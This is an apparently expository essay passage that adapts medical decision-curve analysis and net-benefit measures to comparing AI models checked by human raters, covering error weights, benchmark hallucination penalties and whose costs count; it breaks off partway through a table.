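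The philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce addressed the problem in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884). One of his measures, the "science of the method", is the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which he raised a false alarm. Finley's score is 11/14 − 14/920, or 0.77, while random predictions would score about zero. Beh shows that this measure is the same as the Youden index, which Youden proposed for medical diagnosis in 1950.

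Peirce's other measure, the "utility of the method", takes account of what the predictions are worth. In the modern notation of Rárosi, Boda and colleagues (2019), in *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, it is

(*P* × true positives − *L* × false positives)/*N*

Here a true positive is a predicted tornado that occurred, a false positive is a false alarm, and *N* is the number of predictions. *P* is the profit from each true positive and *L* the loss from each false positive. Finley's predictions have a positive utility if 11*P* exceeds 14*L*, so acting on them was worthwhile only if the loss from a false alarm was less than about 79% of the profit from a correct warning. His score for the science of the method is 0.77 whatever the value of *L*.

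In medicine, *P* and *L* are usually unknown. Dividing the formula by *P* leaves only the ratio *L*/*P* to find, and Vickers and Elkin proposed a way of finding it in 2006. Their method is called decision curve analysis. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted something more informative about clinical value than the usual statistics and less unwieldy than a full decision analysis. A doctor or patient only has to state a treatment threshold, *p*<sub>t</sub>, the medical counterpart of the acting threshold. The ratio *L*/*P* is the odds at that threshold, so

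net benefit = true positives/*N* − (false positives/*N*) × *p*<sub>t</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>)

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For him, a test that finds ten more cancers but leads to 30 more unnecessary biopsies is an improvement, because 30 unnecessary biopsies are as bad as 7.5 missed cancers.

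### The rater as a diagnostic test

A rater who checks an assistant's answers does much the same job as a diagnostic test. The terms correspond as follows.

| Diagnostic testing | Checking an assistant |
|---|---|
| Patient | Answer |
| Disease | Being right |
| Test | Rater |
| Positive result | Approval |
| Treatment | Acting on the answer |
| True positive | Approved right answer (*a*) |
| False positive | Undetected error (*b*) |
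| False negative | Wrongly rejected answer (*c*) |
| True negative | Detected error (*d*) |
| Prevalence, the share of patients with the disease | Accuracy (*A*) |

A right answer takes the place of a disease here because an answer is worth acting on if it is right, just as treatment is worthwhile if the patient has the disease. With the acting threshold *p* in place of *p*<sub>t</sub>, the odds become the error weight *h* and the formula becomes *a* − *h*·*b*.

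Errors tend to get less weight in medical testing than in the use of AI assistants. A false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive for the man considering a biopsy, while an undetected error counts as much as almost 15 approved right answers for the analyst with the company accounts. Medical studies often concern diseases that are dangerous to miss, so they use thresholds well below 50%. An assistant's user can often do the task another way, and acting on a wrong answer may be much worse than rejecting a right one.

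For the example with 1,000 answers, net benefit at two weights is:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 1 | 540 − 120 = 420 | 640 − 165 = 475 |
| *h* = 3 | 540 − 360 = 180 | 640 − 495 = 145 |

The new model has 100 more approved right answers than the old one and 45 more undetected errors. At *h* = 1, it is better by 55 approved right answers. At *h* = 3, the 45 errors cancel out 135 approved right answers, so the old model is better by 35.

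Net benefit cannot exceed a model's accuracy, because at best raters approve every right answer and no wrong ones. The limits here are 600 and 700.

### What sensitivity and specificity leave out

Studies of diagnostic tests usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. For raters, sensitivity is the share of right answers they approve, *a*/*A*, and specificity is the share of wrong answers they reject, 1 − *f*. From the old model to the new one, sensitivity rises from 90% to 91.4% and specificity falls from 70% to 45%.

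Sensitivity and specificity measure how well raters can judge a model's answers, but they don't reflect how often the model is right or how much harm an undetected error does. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, as they do for the old model, but the model is right only 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, they would approve 180 right ones and 240 wrong ones. Sensitivity and specificity would be the same as before, but the net benefit would be −60 even at *h* = 1, and users would do better to ignore the assistant.

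The Youden index combines the two by adding them and subtracting one. It falls from 0.60 for the old model to 0.36 for the new one. To see what weight this implies, write net benefit in terms of sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp):

*a* − *h*·*b* = *A*·Se − *h*·(1 − *A*)·(1 − Sp)

If *h* equals *A*/(1 − *A*), the right-hand side becomes *A*·(Se + Sp − 1), which is accuracy times the Youden index. The index therefore weights an undetected error by the odds that an answer is right. Those odds are 1.5 for the old model and 2.33 for the new one, so an undetected error from the more accurate model counts for more, even though it does the same harm to a user who acts on it.

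Rousson and Zumbrunn give a medical example of what can go wrong, using data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. They predicted each person's risk from age, sex, weight, cholesterol and blood pressure. The Youden index was highest when they counted everyone with a predicted risk above 30.6% as positive. But the resulting yes-or-no test was useful only to doctors whose own treatment threshold was close to that figure. As a doctor's threshold moved away from it, the test's net benefit soon fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

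### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain on a day when it rained would score (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, for that day.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, describe a cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. If surgeons miss the spread, the cancer comes back, whereas removing the nodes unnecessarily does relatively little harm. A doctor might therefore operate once the probability of spread reaches just 5%, which means treating a missed case as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary operation. The doctor can choose between two tests.

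| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 50% |
| Specificity | 50% | 95% |
| Youden index | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.169 | 0.098 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The specific test has a much better Brier score, even though it misses half of the patients whose cancer has spread. Most patients have no spread, so a test that seldom raises a false alarm makes few mistakes overall. At the 5% threshold, operating on everyone without testing has a net benefit of 0.158, which is also higher than that of the specific test. The two tests have the same Youden index, and their net benefits are equal at a threshold of 20%, where the threshold odds equal the odds of having the disease.

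When a test gives only a yes or a no, read as probabilities of 1 and 0, the Brier score is the share of verdicts that are wrong, because each wrong verdict adds 1 to the total and each correct one adds nothing. For an assistant's raters, this is the rater error rate *E*, which is lower for the old model in the example.

Assel and colleagues also tried a version that replaces 1 and 0 with the share of patients with each result who had the disease. The scores moved closer together, at 0.139 and 0.117, but the specific test still scored better. Collecting confidence ratings, as Wen and colleagues did, would not solve the problem either. A Brier score based on those ratings would show whether the raters' confidence was justified, but it would count confident approval of a harmless mistake as much as confident approval of a dangerous one.

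### Expected misclassification cost

One way to include harm is to assign a cost to each kind of wrong verdict and calculate the average. If a false positive costs *C*<sub>FP</sub>, a false negative costs *C*<sub>FN</sub> and the prevalence is π, the expected misclassification cost is

*C*<sub>FP</sub>·(1 − π)·(1 − Sp) + *C*<sub>FN</sub>·π·(1 − Se)

Prevalence determines how many people are at risk of each kind of mistake. If hardly anyone has the disease, even a small false-positive rate can account for most of the harm from errors. Both the prevalence and the harm from each kind of mistake may be uncertain, and *Human Versus Machine* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2022) compares human and machine performance under different assumptions about them.

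For an assistant, π is the model's accuracy. If wrongly rejecting a right answer has a weight of 1 and an undetected error has a weight of *h*, the expression reduces to *c* + *h*·*b*, the weighted sum of rater errors. Net benefit is *A* minus this sum. Two tests given to the same patients have the same prevalence, so the test with the lower weighted sum has the higher net benefit.

The rankings can disagree when two models have different accuracies, as they did in the example at *h* = 1. At *h* = 3, the cost per 1,000 answers is 420 for the old model and 555 for the new one. The old model has the lower cost at every positive weight, because raters wrongly reject 60 answers from each model but miss more errors in the new one. The calculation leaves out the new model's 100 additional right answers.

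### The weighted comparison

Mallett and colleagues proposed a related measure in the *BMJ* in 2012 for comparing two diagnostic tests. Their weighted comparison is

ΔSe + [(1 − π)/π] × *r* × ΔSp

where ΔSe and ΔSp are the changes in sensitivity and specificity, and *r* is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true one. This ratio plays the part of *h*. The measure expresses a loss of specificity in terms of sensitivity, so that a reader can see whether one makes up for the other. Multiplying it by π gives the difference in net benefit, provided that π is the same for both tests.

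The formula takes only one prevalence, so an evaluator comparing two models would have to choose which model's accuracy to enter. At *h* = 1, entering the old model's 60% gives a loss of 91 approved right answers per 1,000 and entering the new model's 70% gives a loss of 65, but the true difference is a gain of 55.

Higher accuracy accounts for the missing part. Suppose the new model's answers were as hard to judge as they are now, but only 600 were right. Raters would approve about 549 right answers and 220 wrong ones, for a net benefit of 329, which is 91 below the old model's. Raising the number of right answers from 600 to 700 then adds 146, for a total change of +55.

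The weighted comparison does work when only the check changes. A developer might want to know whether raters do better with a search engine, or whether ten minutes per answer is enough. Each group of raters would then judge the same answers, and π would be the accuracy of the model that wrote them. Expected misclassification cost also suits this purpose.

### When the new model changes the answers

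Net benefit counts only the patients whom doctors treat. Rousson and Zumbrunn see no obvious reason for this restriction and define a corresponding benefit for the untreated. Healthy people gain *L* by avoiding unnecessary treatment, while sick people who go untreated lose *P*. In the notation for assistants, the two quantities are:

- benefit from approved answers: *aP* − *bL*
- benefit from rejected answers: *dL* − *cP*

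For two tests given to the same patients, it makes no difference which one a researcher uses. A switch from one test to the other changes both by the same amount. Subtracting one benefit from the other shows why:

(*aP* − *bL*) − (*dL* − *cP*) = *AP* − (1 − *A*)*L* = *A*(*P* + *L*) − *L*

The right-hand side depends only on the prevalence and the stakes, and changing the test cannot alter how many patients are ill. Replacing a language model, however, changes how many answers are right. If accuracy changes by Δ*A*, the changes in the two benefits differ by (*P* + *L*)·Δ*A*.

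In the example, with *P* and *L* both equal to 1, the two versions point in opposite directions.

| Per 1,000 answers | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from approved answers | 540 − 120 = 420 | 640 − 165 = 475 | +55 |
| Benefit from rejected answers | 280 − 60 = 220 | 135 − 60 = 75 | −145 |

The changes differ by 200, which is (1 + 1) × 100.

The benefit from rejected answers falls because it measures how much the raters' check adds compared with accepting every answer. Accepting every answer from the old model would give a user 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, a net benefit of 200. The check raises that to 420, a gain of 220. Accepting every answer from the new model would give a net benefit of 700 − 300 = 400, and the check adds only 75. It adds less partly because there are fewer errors to catch and partly because raters catch a smaller share of them.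 Users are still better off with the new model at this weight, since their net benefit with the check rises from 420 to 475.

This version in effect credits a model for producing errors that raters catch. If a model's 1,000 answers are all absurd and raters reject every one, its benefit from rejected answers is 1,000, the highest possible. A model whose 1,000 answers are all correct and approved scores zero. Net benefit as defined for approved answers reverses these scores, giving the absurd model zero and the perfect one 1,000. Crediting a detected error makes sense only if catching it has some value of its own.

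An evaluator could make this mistake quite naturally by treating errors as the disease and raters as the test that finds them. In medicine, it is a matter of convention which group counts as positive. To make their measure independent of that choice, Rousson and Zumbrunn recommend an overall net benefit that adds the two versions together, each in its own unit:

*a* + *d* − *b*·*L*/*P* − *c*·*P*/*L*

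This is a reasonable way to compare tests on the same patients, but when used to compare models, it still gives credit for detected errors. With *P* = *L* = 1, the old model scores 640 and the new one 550, even though the new one serves users better at that weight.

### Reweighting balanced studies

A study of undetected errors needs enough wrong answers. If a model is right 98% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 answers contains only about 20 errors, too few for a good estimate of how often raters miss them. Researchers may therefore choose equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Case-control studies in medicine similarly include more people with a disease than a random sample would.

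Such a sample can show the shares of right and of wrong answers that raters approve, but its totals don't show how often users would get each kind of answer. In the example below, researchers draw 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each model, and raters approve the same shares as before.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved right answers in the sample | 450 | 457 |
| Undetected errors in the sample | 150 | 275 |
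| Net benefit at *h* = 1, without reweighting | 300 | 182 |
| Weight for each right answer | 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 | 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 |
| Weight for each wrong answer | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 | 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 |
| Net benefit at *h* = 1, after reweighting | 420 | 475 |

Without reweighting, the old model appears better by 118, because balancing the sample removes the new model's main advantage, making fewer errors. The weights restore each model's real proportions of right and wrong answers, and the new model is again better by 55. Each model needs its own weights because their accuracies differ.

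Rousson and Zumbrunn use the same correction for case-control studies, taking sensitivity and specificity from the study and the true prevalence from another source. If the prevalence is unknown, they suggest repeating the calculation for a range of plausible values. For assistants, this means finding out how often each model is right on the questions users really ask. Suppose those questions are harder than the test questions, and the old and new models are right 30% and 40% of the time instead of 60% and 70%. If raters still approve the same shares of right and wrong answers, the old model's net benefit at *h* = 1 is 270 − 210 = 60, and the new model's is about 366 − 330 = 36. The old model is now the better choice, even though the new model's accuracy is still ten points higher.

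The distortion in a real study can be considerable. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested a breast cancer risk model on people from the Rotterdam Study, a large Dutch population study. The full group had 1.69 times as many cancers as the model predicted. In samples enriched with cancer patients, the ratio was 18.38. Weighting brought the ratio down to 1.68 and also corrected the estimates of net benefit.

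Restoring the overall proportions was not enough in that study, because people who had stayed in it longer were more likely to enter the comparison group. The researchers therefore weighted each person by one divided by the probability of being selected. Wrong answers may need the same weighting. Suppose 100 of the new model's 300 errors are on easy questions and raters approve 25 of them, while the other 200 are on hard questions and raters approve 140. If a study includes all the easy errors but only half of the hard ones, raters will approve about 95 of 200, or 47.5%. Counting each hard error twice gives 165 of 300, the correct 55%.

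Reweighting cannot correct for a change in how raters behave. Raters who notice that half of the answers are wrong may become more suspicious than they would be with a model that is usually right, and so catch errors they would otherwise miss. Researchers can check for this effect by giving other raters a sample with the model's natural error rate and comparing how often the two groups approve the same answers.

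## How the error weight is estimated

In the example with 1,000 answers, the new model is better at *h* = 1 and the old one is better at *h* = 3, so choosing between them requires at least a rough value for *h*. An evaluator can calculate *h* with the cost formula if someone knows how much an approved right answer saves and how much a rejected answer and an undetected error cost. Often nobody knows these amounts, but the evaluator can still estimate *h* by asking users how sure they would need to be before acting, having them choose between assistants that make different mistakes, or working out the costs from records.

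### Asking for an acting threshold

The quickest method is to describe a task to the user and ask how likely an answer must be to be right before she would act on it. If she says 95%, *h* is 0.95/0.05 = 19, meaning she would accept one wrong answer for every 19 right ones. She may find it easier to say how many answers out of 20 could be wrong before she would rather do the work herself. Either way, the question has to include what she would do without the answer, because that affects the threshold.

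In *Guiding treatment decisions in early breast cancer*, Doornkamp, de Wreede and colleagues (2026) compared MammaPrint and OncotypeDX, two genomic tests that help doctors decide which patients should have chemotherapy. They assumed that chemotherapy is worthwhile if it lowers a patient's ten-year risk of distant metastases or death from breast cancer by at least five percentage points. At that threshold, doctors treat 20 patients to prevent one such event, so each treatment counts as a twentieth of an event. In one simulated group of 1,000 patients, giving everyone chemotherapy would prevent 36 events, but the 1,000 treatments count as 50 events, so the net benefit is about −14. Choosing patients by clinical information alone led to 220 treatments and prevented 16 events, for a net benefit of about 5. Adding a genomic test raised the net benefit by 1.6 to 3.4.

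Doornkamp and colleagues took the 5% figure from MINDACT, a trial of MammaPrint that had suggested it as clinically relevant, rather than from patients. They note that recent guidelines set no threshold and advise doctors to discuss the expected benefit with each patient, so they also tried 3%. The tests stayed in the same order, but by the same arithmetic, treating everyone would have a net benefit of about +6 instead of −14.

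For users of assistants, who often need to be nearly certain, small differences in the stated threshold matter even more.

| Acting threshold | Error weight (*h*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 98% | 49 |
| 99% | 99 |

Someone might say 95% one day and 99% the next without changing her mind, yet the second answer implies that an undetected error is five times as bad. If the analyst with the company accounts had guessed 97% instead of 94%, her *h* would be about 32 instead of about 15.

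Averaging several users' thresholds causes a similar problem. Thresholds of 90% and 99% correspond to weights of 9 and 99, which average 54. Averaging the thresholds first gives 94.5%, which corresponds to a weight of only about 17. The average of the weights gives the correct total for the two users if a right answer is worth the same to both.

### Assumed weights in medical AI

Evaluations of medical AI can assume a threshold rather than ask people for one. Chen, Chan and Chan (2026), in *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening*, pooled 28 studies of screening for an eye disease that can cause blindness. AI read the photographs in some studies, and human graders read them in others. A referral threshold of 10% means accepting ten referrals for each person who has the disease. Nine of those referrals are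 unnecessary, so a missed case counts nine times as much as an unnecessary referral. At this threshold, AI had a net benefit of 140.7 per 1,000 people screened, compared with 120.8 for human grading. The weight is an assumption rather than a measurement, because the researchers chose a range of thresholds they described as plausible.

The assumption may matter little here because AI had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity for three of the four conditions in the study. At the same prevalence, a test that is better on both measures has the higher net benefit at every positive weight, so the weight can change which test ranks higher only when one has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity.

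Choosing a cut-off also implies a weight. In *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 569 samples of breast cells, 212 of them malignant. With a cut-off that balanced the two kinds of error, it had a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 99.2%. A cut-off that prioritised sensitivity changed these to 99.1% and 86.6%. Across the 569 samples, the second cut-off finds about six more cancers and raises about 45 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a cancer is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who prefers the second cut-off must believe this, but the calculation is not evidence that they are right.

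### Choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between hypothetical options that differ in the same few respects. Researchers look for the point at which the choice changes, so participants don't have to name a probability.

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, used this method for CT colonography, a scan that looks for cancer and polyps in the bowel. They analysed the choices of 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals. The standard scan in the experiment found 85% of cancers and gave a correct all-clear to 95% of people without cancer. An "enhanced" scan found 95% of cancers but could raise more false alarms. Among 5,000 people screened, about ten would have cancer, so the enhanced scan would find one more. The researchers varied the number of additional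 false alarms from none to 4,250 and recorded the highest number at which each participant still preferred the enhanced scan. Every false alarm meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, and participants learned that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. A second set of choices dealt with polyps, which can develop into cancer.

The medians were as follows.

| Additional false alarms accepted | Patients | Professionals |
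|---|---|---|
| For one more cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| For one more person with polyps found | 22 | 6 |

Patients accepted 3.4 times as many false alarms as professionals did to detect a cancer, and 3.7 times as many to detect polyps. If one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, the median patient was willing to accept eight or nine perforations among the people screened to find one more cancer, and the median professional two or three. The true figure for patients may be higher, because 4,250 false alarms was the largest number offered. Twenty-seven patients and three professionals preferred the enhanced scan for detecting cancer no matter how many false alarms it raised.

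The ratios for polyps appear slightly too high. Boone and colleagues seem to have applied the fall in specificity to all 5,000 people, but only the 3,750 without polyps can have a false alarm. Correcting for this gives 16.5 for patients and 4.5 for professionals, which leaves the difference between the groups unchanged.

A false alarm corresponds to an undetected error, so *h* for the median patient would be 1/4,250. None of these numbers is an error weight for an assistant, but the same study design could be used to estimate one. Suppose an evaluator asks users to choose between two assistants, one with 540 approved right answers and 120 undetected errors per 1,000, and another with 640 approved right answers and a number of undetected errors that the evaluator varies. If a user prefers the second assistant until its undetected errors reach 130, then 100 more approved right answers just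 offset ten more undetected errors, and her *h* is 10.

The results depend heavily on how researchers present the choices. Boone and colleagues showed further slides about the possible harms to participants who accepted very high numbers of false alarms. About a third of those who had been unwilling to give up the enhanced scan then did so at some point. Participants saw each choice as percentages and as numbers of people, and the two formats can lead to different answers. The median patient accepted a fall in specificity of 85 percentage points for cancer and 55 for polyps. The fall for cancer is only about one and a half times as large, but it means nearly 200 times as many false alarms per case found because cancer is much rarer. If patients thought mainly in percentage points, the figure of 4,250 largely reflects the rarity of cancer rather than how much worse they thought it was to miss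 one.

Training can reduce misunderstandings. A later US survey, *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk*, explained true-positive and true-negative rates and gave participants quizzes with feedback before they chose. But the choices still have no consequences for the people making them, and Boone and colleagues acknowledge that people may act differently in real life.

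### Adding up recorded costs

Records show what actual errors cost the people who made them. Software developers often keep such records, and they commonly claim that a defect found late can cost 100 times as much to fix as one found early. This would seem to justify a very large weight for undetected errors in code that an assistant writes.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence behind the common belief that defects cost much more to fix later. They traced nearly every citation to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to related works. The book used figures from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, but the original data points are unavailable. Two of these sources don't make clear whether "cost" means working time or money. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM later reported late-to-early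 cost ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, also without the underlying data. Other records suggest a much smaller difference. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. In the vast majority of their results, issues did not take significantly longer to resolve when developers left them until a later phase. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a development method from the employer of two of the paper's four authors. They argue that this method mainly improves record-keeping and could not have removed a large effect by itself. Still, teams that keep such careful records may be unusual. The study is good evidence against using 100 as a general rule, but some projects may well have defects that become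 very expensive over time.

Even a reliable cost ratio is not yet an error weight. Suppose an assistant writes a piece of code that saves a programmer ten hours if it is right. A defect takes one hour to fix if she finds it during review and 100 hours if it gets through. If she fixes the defects she finds, a detected error still saves her nine hours, while an undetected one loses her 90. Then

*h* = (9 + 90)/(10 − 9) = 99

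But if she throws away faulty code and writes it by hand, a detected error saves nothing and costs her, say, an hour of review. In that case

*h* = (−1 + 90)/(10 + 1) ≈ 8

A ratio of 100 to one can therefore mean a weight *h* of 99 or of 8, depending on what the programmer does when she finds a defect. If she fixes it, *h* is only 1.5/1.2 − 1 = 0.25 with NASA's figures.

Records also leave out part of the harm. A log of repair times includes the programmers' hours but not the losses of customers whose orders disappeared, and it omits errors that nobody noticed. The average recorded harm is too high an estimate for undetected errors as a whole if most of the unnoticed ones were harmless, and too low if they did serious damage that no one traced to the code.

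### Penalties in AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks that deduct points for wrong answers also give errors a weight. The penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has the same form as *h*, but uses the model's confidence target instead of the user's acting threshold. The paper lists the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews mark answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". This sets the penalty to zero, so a model scores best by always guessing.

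The paper argues that basing penalties on real-world harm is impractical, and that the targets could be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the instructions state them. Such penalties are reasonable for testing whether a model declines when it should, but they aren't meant to estimate harm, so they don't help find *h*.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of factual knowledge, which the company Artificial Analysis runs. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). A model gains points for right answers, loses points for wrong ones and scores nothing for declining. The score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). A wrong answer therefore cancels one right answer, which corresponds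 to an acting threshold of 50%.

This penalty is mild for its purpose, because under this rule a model still gains on average by guessing whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued in its launch article that a model should never make up facts, whereas attempts that might fail can be useful in other work, such as coding.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers affects which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and gives wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, which implies that it is right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 would lead by about nine points. With the actual penalty of one, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by eight, and with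 a penalty of three it would lead by more than 40.

Artificial Analysis also uses the results in its overall Intelligence Index, but there it replaces the net score with two separate components. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index. Another 5% is one minus the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model got wrong or declined. The effective penalty for a wrong answer therefore varies from model to model. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200. If it answers one more question instead of declining, a wrong answer lowers its index score about 3.3 times as much as a right answer would raise it. For a model with 600 right answers and only 40 wrong ones, the ratio is about 1.4. Since the penalty per mistake is smaller for more careful models, the weights are unlikely to have come from asking users about harm.

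All these rules compare a wrong answer with declining to answer, and they apply the same penalty whether or not a user would notice the mistake. In the example with 1,000 answers, the new model scores higher at any penalty because it has more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Yet at *h* = 3 the old model has the higher net benefit, because raters catch many more of its errors. A score from these rules equals net benefit only for a user who accepts every answer.

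### Errors of different severity

*h* is the average weight of all undetected errors, which range from a misspelt street name to the wrong dose of a drug. The total harm is the sum of the errors' individual weights, which equals the number of errors multiplied by *h*. Two models can share one value of *h* only if their undetected errors are equally harmful on average.

Suppose the old model's 120 undetected errors have an average weight of 3, but the new model's 165 are only half as harmful. Then, per 1,000 answers:

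| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit with *h* = 3 for both | 540 − 360 = 180 | 640 − 495 = 145 |
| Net benefit with each model's own weight | 540 − 360 = 180 | 640 − 247.5 = 392.5 |

The new model is better by 212.5, but a common weight of 3 makes the old model appear better by 35. Pooling the errors of both models gives an average weight of about 2.1, which doesn't solve the problem because the models then come out almost equal.

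The eye-screening studies suggest that such differences occur in practice. In the results that Chen and colleagues pooled, AI missed about 13% of people with any diabetic retinopathy, and human graders missed about 19%. For sight-threatening retinopathy, AI missed about 4% and human graders about 16%. Human graders missed cases about one and a half times as often as AI overall, but about four times as often when the disease threatened sight. Giving every missed case the same weight would therefore understate AI's advantage. The comparison is indirect, because the two sets of studies examined different patients.

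Some benchmarks roughly separate errors by severity. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark called Harvey LAB, a task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The rule doesn't penalize trivial hallucinations. But because scores can't go below zero, work with a dangerous hallucination scores no worse than work that merely leaves out something the client asked for.

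A developer who wants separate weights could have experts grade a sample of each model's undetected errors without knowing which model made them. The sample must be large, because a few serious errors can largely determine the average. Suppose four of the new model's 165 undetected errors are serious, with a weight of 30 each, and the other 161 have a weight of 0.5. The four serious errors then account for 120 of the total weight of 200.5. A random sample of 50 errors has a 23% chance of including none of the four, in which case the experts would estimate the average weight at 0.5 instead of about 1.2.

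### Whose costs count

A letting agent uses an assistant to draft notices to tenants. A correct notice saves him 20 minutes, and a draft he rejects wastes five. If he sends a wrong notice, he loses 55 minutes overall and the tenant spends 25 hours (1,500 minutes) sorting it out. Counting only the agent's time, *h* is (55 − 5)/(20 + 5) = 2. If we add the tenant's time to his loss, *h* is (1,555 − 5)/(20 + 5) = 62.

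The estimation method can affect whose interests the error weight reflects, even if nobody chose this deliberately. If an evaluator asks agents for their acting thresholds, most will probably think of their own time unless the question mentions the tenants. A company's records contain the company's own costs. A choice experiment measures its participants' preferences, and Boone and colleagues would have obtained very different ratios if they had recruited only professionals or only patients.

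Boone and colleagues describe a case for each group: clinicians understand the tests best and have the broadest view of their advantages and drawbacks, patients undergo the tests, and society pays for them. The paper doesn't choose among the groups. In screening, the same patient risks both an unnecessary colonoscopy and a missed cancer. But the tenant gets nothing from the 20 minutes that the agent saves, so the agent's willingness to take the risk is a poor reason for imposing it on her.

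Which weight to use depends on the decision. The agent's own weight helps to predict which drafts he will send. A developer deciding which model to release should use a weight that includes the tenants' losses, since the choice affects them too. Requiring the agent to compensate tenants for their losses would bring the two weights closer, but only when tenants discover the error and can prove its cause.

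Adding up the losses of different people also assumes that an hour or a pound is worth the same to each of them. The patients in the colonography study had much lower household incomes than the professionals, but they typically said they would pay £201–500 for a scan that found more cancers, compared with £101–200 for the professionals. Each pound was presumably a greater sacrifice for the patients, so comparing the amounts in pounds understates how much more they valued the better scan.

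If the two models in the example with 1,000 answers drafted the agent's notices, and he caught errors as often as the raters did, he would narrowly prefer the new model at *h* = 2. Its net benefit would be 310, compared with 300 for the old model. At *h* = 62, which counts the tenants' time, the new model is much worse than the old one, and both have a net benefit far below zero. The agent should then write the notices himself unless he can find a much better way of checking them.

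## The weight at which the preferred model changes

The letting agent narrowly preferred the new model at an error weight of 2, but at a weight of 3 the old model has the higher net benefit. The models have equal net benefit at some weight between 2 and 3, and an evaluator who knows that weight only has to decide whether *h* is above or below it.

### The break-even weight

Let Δ*a* be the change in approved right answers from the old model to the new one, and Δ*b* the change in undetected errors. Net benefit then changes by Δ*a* − *h*·Δ*b*, which is zero at the break-even weight:

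*h* = Δ*a*/Δ*b*

In the example with 1,000 answers, the preferred model changes at a weight of 100/45, or about 2.2. The corresponding acting threshold is Δ*a*/(Δ*a* + Δ*b*) = 100/145, or 69%. In effect, the new model adds 145 approved answers, of which 69% are right. A user should prefer the new model if they would act on an answer with a 69% chance of being right, and the old model if they need to be surer.

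The estimate of *h* can therefore be quite rough. The analyst with the company accounts had a weight of 14.75. Even if that were five times too high, the old model would still be better for her.

A break-even weight exists only when approved right answers and undetected errors change in the same direction.

| Approved right answers | Undetected errors | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| More | More | New below the break-even weight, old above it |
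| Fewer | Fewer | Old below the break-even weight, new above it |
| More, or no change | Fewer, or no change | New at every positive weight |
| Fewer, or no change | More, or no change | Old at every positive weight |

The second row describes a new model that is more cautious. If it gives 40 fewer approved right answers and 20 fewer undetected errors, the break-even weight is 2, and the new model is better for users whose weight is above 2. The last two rows apply only if at least one of the two numbers changes, since otherwise the models are equal.

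All this assumes the same error weight for both models. If the new model's undetected errors were on average half as harmful as the old model's, the new model would be better at every positive weight.

Medical laboratories face similar choices. *Comparison of three rapid diagnostic tests for bloodstream infections* (Smith, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) found that each test was useful under different conditions, depending on how common the pathogen was and on the relative importance of the possible errors.

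### The decision curve for the example

A decision curve shows the net benefit of each option at every weight. In the example, a user can choose either model with the raters' check, either model without it, or no model. Without the check, she accepts every answer, so every wrong answer is an undetected error. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 answers, leaving out the effort of checking.

| Option | Net benefit | *h* = 0 | *h* = 1 | *h* = 3 | *h* = 6 |
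|---|---|---|---|---|---|
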